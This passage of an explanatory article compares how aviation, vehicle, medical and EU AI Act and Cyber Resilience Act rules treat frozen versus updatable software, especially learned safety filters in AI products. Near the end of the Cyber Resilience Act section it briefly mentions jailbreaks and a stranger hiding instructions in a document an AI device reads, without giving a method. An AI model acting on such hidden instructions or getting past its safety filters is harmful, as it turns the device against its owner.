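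The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the United States, are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that is meant to supply more of the detail. It was still in development when EASA published Issue 02, and the agency planned to use it to work out how applicants can show compliance. Drafts of the first edition deal with models trained before approval, so they make the same assumption as the concept paper.

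### Road vehicles

Car regulators approve a *type*, meaning a design, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of cars that match it. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, ties the approved type to its software through an identifier called the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation the software must satisfy, so the identifier for steering, which falls under Regulation 79, is the R79SWIN. The manufacturer records which software versions belong to each identifier, and an inspector can read the identifier through a standard port in the car.

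If a manufacturer retrains the network that keeps a car in its lane, it must check whether the change affects anything the steering approval covers before sending out the update. If it does, the manufacturer applies for an extension or a new approval, and the updated cars receive a new software identifier, the R79SWIN. An update to the music player doesn't change that identifier. The manufacturer must also show that if an update fails, the car returns to the previous version or enters a safe state.

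The identifier is weaker evidence than a cryptographic hash, because the manufacturer chooses it instead of calculating it from the software. The regulation requires the manufacturer to provide protections, but if somebody got past them, a car with altered software could still report the approved identifier.

Regulation 156 applies only to vehicles that permit software updates, so it does not require a manufacturer to build in an update channel. Its companion, Regulation 155, requires manufacturers to monitor cyberattacks on their vehicles and respond to them. A manufacturer of a car with frozen software would still have to respond to a new attack, even if only by recalling the car.

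### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits both a freeze and planned changes. It places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or protect people from dangerous machinery. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

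When a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that many providers assess their own systems, so a regulator may not examine the planned changes before the sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. For machinery, the European Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation keeps its own approval system, which has to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

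Under the transitional rules, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with an old, poorly tested filter therefore has a reason not to redesign it, since a significant change would trigger the full set of duties. Small repairs should not trigger them, but a cautious company may put those off too.

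Once the duties apply to a system, a freeze does not excuse a known failure to comply. The provider has to correct the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A provider that has made correction impossible can only disable, withdraw or recall the system, all of which are more expensive.

A new part of the Act already applies directly to guardrails. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, list refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers as examples of such safeguards. These are the kinds of learned safety layer that a manufacturer might want to freeze.

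The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, including ways around the safeguards themselves. A provider that has locked an image generator's filter can't fix it when somebody publishes a bypass. The recitals limit the duty to measures that are reasonable for the particular system and list open-source release as one factor, so a downloadable model is not automatically unlawful. But under the recitals, whether safeguards are adequate also depends partly on the state of the art, and a filter that met that standard at release may not meet it a year later. The risk is clearest for a manufacturer that keeps selling new units with the old filter.

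### The duty to update connected products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, goes furthest towards requiring updates. It covers hardware and software whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties begin to apply, manufacturers must, where applicable, design products so that security updates can fix their flaws. Where appropriate, those updates should install automatically unless the user opts out.

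The manufacturer also has to handle flaws throughout a *support period* of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Products with a longer life should get longer support, and the Act's recitals give microprocessors and industrial control systems as examples. A company that expects its device to work for ten years therefore can't just choose the minimum. A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

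Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more information within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. These duties also cover products sold before the Act applies in full. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they continue after the support period ends, so the maker of an old frozen device may have to report a flaw that it no longer has to repair.

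It is less clear when a jailbreak would count as an actively exploited vulnerability, which the Act defines as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. An owner getting past the filter on their own device does not meet that condition. The case for reporting is much stronger if a stranger does it to somebody else's device, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the device reads.

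### Can an unpatchable product comply?

An unpatchable product can probably comply with the Cyber Resilience Act when it is released, but it may stop complying when someone finds a serious flaw. The Act lists the properties a product must have, including the ability to receive security updates, and separately lists what the manufacturer must do about flaws during the support period.

Manufacturers can justify leaving out some of the properties. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that does not represent its official position, explain that a property may be inapplicable if it is incompatible with the nature of the product or if no risk makes it necessary. The manufacturer must give its reasons in the technical documentation and address any remaining risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments.

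Code in mask ROM is incompatible with updates, but a manufacturer that chose mask ROM when rewritable memory would have worked may struggle to convince an authority that the incompatibility comes from the nature of the product. The manufacturer would have a stronger argument if the product had very little code and few outside connections, and if an update channel would have been the easiest way to attack it.

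The duties for handling flaws always apply. They do not require a patch for every flaw, however, and the European Commission staff give examples of how the response depends on the risk:

| Flaw | Possible response |
|---|---|
| An attacker can take over a smart home hub from a distance | An immediate patch and advice to users |
| A router contains a faulty library function that its program never calls | A written record, and removal in the next regular release |
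| An attacker can misuse an office printer after breaking a seal and soldering wires to its circuit board | A written record and advice to users |

An unpatchable product could stay on the market with a flaw like the printer's, or with one that users can avoid by turning off a feature. With a flaw like the hub's, it could stay only if there were another effective remedy. According to the FAQs, if a very significant risk cannot be remedied, particularly in hardware, the manufacturer may have to withdraw the product from sale or recall it. The Commission's staff expect such cases to be exceptional. The checkm8 flaw in iPhones falls between these examples, because an attacker needs to hold the phone but does not need to open it.

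The chance of a recall depends on how often people find serious flaws. If flaws appear independently at the rates assumed earlier for the two invented products, the heater's cut-off has about a 1% chance of at least one serious flaw in ten years, while the language filter has a 98% chance of at least one within the first two years. Not all of these would be security flaws that require a recall, but a manufacturer could reasonably accept the heater's risk and would be unwise to accept the filter's.

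The maker of a finished product can't pass this responsibility to the supplier of a frozen component. If the supplier no longer fixes its filter, European Commission staff expect the maker to disable the affected function, replace the component or write a patch itself. The maker can do none of these if the filter is permanently built in and the product cannot work without it.

### When a customer wants the freeze

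The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to offer updates but does not require customers to install them. Users can turn off automatic installation, and the manufacturer is not responsible under the Act if they do. A factory could therefore keep a tested version on its machines while the manufacturer released new ones. The factory might eventually stop getting fixes for that version, because a manufacturer may support only its latest software if customers can move to it without paying for the software or for new equipment.

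A contract cannot remove the duty entirely. For a product made specially for one business, the manufacturer and the customer can agree to a less secure default setting or agree that the customer will pay for updates. European Commission staff list only these two exceptions, even for products that run on closed networks.

Under the Act, manufacturers should also keep security updates separate from new functions where technically feasible. This separation helps a customer who wants to freeze a model's behaviour but still repair the software around it. It helps less when the flaw is in a learned filter, because the repair changes what the filter blocks. The FAQs allow a combined update in a similar case, where a PDF reader needs stricter file checks and will then reject some files it used to open.

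A security update does not normally change a product's legal status, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidance on the Act that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, although authorities are expected to consult it. An update may count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for example by adding a new external connection. The law then treats the result as a new product. The support period does not automatically restart, but the manufacturer has to reconsider its length.

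Like the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act exempts older products. A product on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the design requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. EU product law normally treats each unit separately, so selling one unit early does not exempt units the manufacturer sells later, although it would under the AI Act's transitional rule.

### Products and services outside the Act

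A heater controller whose only input is its own built-in sensor would probably fall outside the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, because it has no data connection. Adding a USB port could bring it under the Act. The Act also excludes medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment that are covered by their own legislation, as well as products made only for defence or national security. Manufacturers in these sectors must follow their sector's rules, some of which also require them to respond to security flaws.

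Most hosted AI models are outside the Act as well. Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's guidance, software that users only access remotely is not a product. A website usually isn't covered, even if it does the same job as a downloadable app that is.

The exception is a remote service that a manufacturer builds for its own product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a company sells a talking toy and runs the toy's language model on its own servers, the Act covers both the toy and the model's service. If the company instead rents a general-purpose model from another provider, the Act probably doesn't cover that provider's service, though the company must still keep the toy secure. The AI Act has no such general exclusion, and its new ban applies to image generators that people use through a website.

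### What each regime fixes, permits and demands

The regimes differ most in what they expect once the product is in use:

| Regime | What it fixes | Changes it permits | What it demands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The authorised version and purpose | Changes in an approved plan, or after a new review where needed | Patches for devices that can connect to the internet |
| EASA's concept papers | The trained model at approval | New versions under configuration control | Records that allow the approved version to be reproduced |
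| UN Regulation 156 | The software versions behind each identifier | Updates, with a new approval or extension where needed | Safe handling of failed updates |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The design and purpose that the provider assessed | Planned changes, or others after a new assessment | Monitoring, and correction, disabling, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The purpose and the security requirements | Security updates, and larger changes after a new assessment | Handling of flaws for the support period, and reports of attacks |

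A manufacturer can lawfully freeze a small part of a product under any of these regimes if it can still protect users when that part fails. For example, it could put a payment limit in read-only memory and keep a way to update the software around it. Freezing a learned filter in a connected product is legally much riskier, since the manufacturer could do little short of a recall if the filter failed.

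None of the five gives a customer a general right to keep using a hosted model, so how long a pinned version stays available depends mainly on the provider's retirement schedule and what the customer can negotiate.
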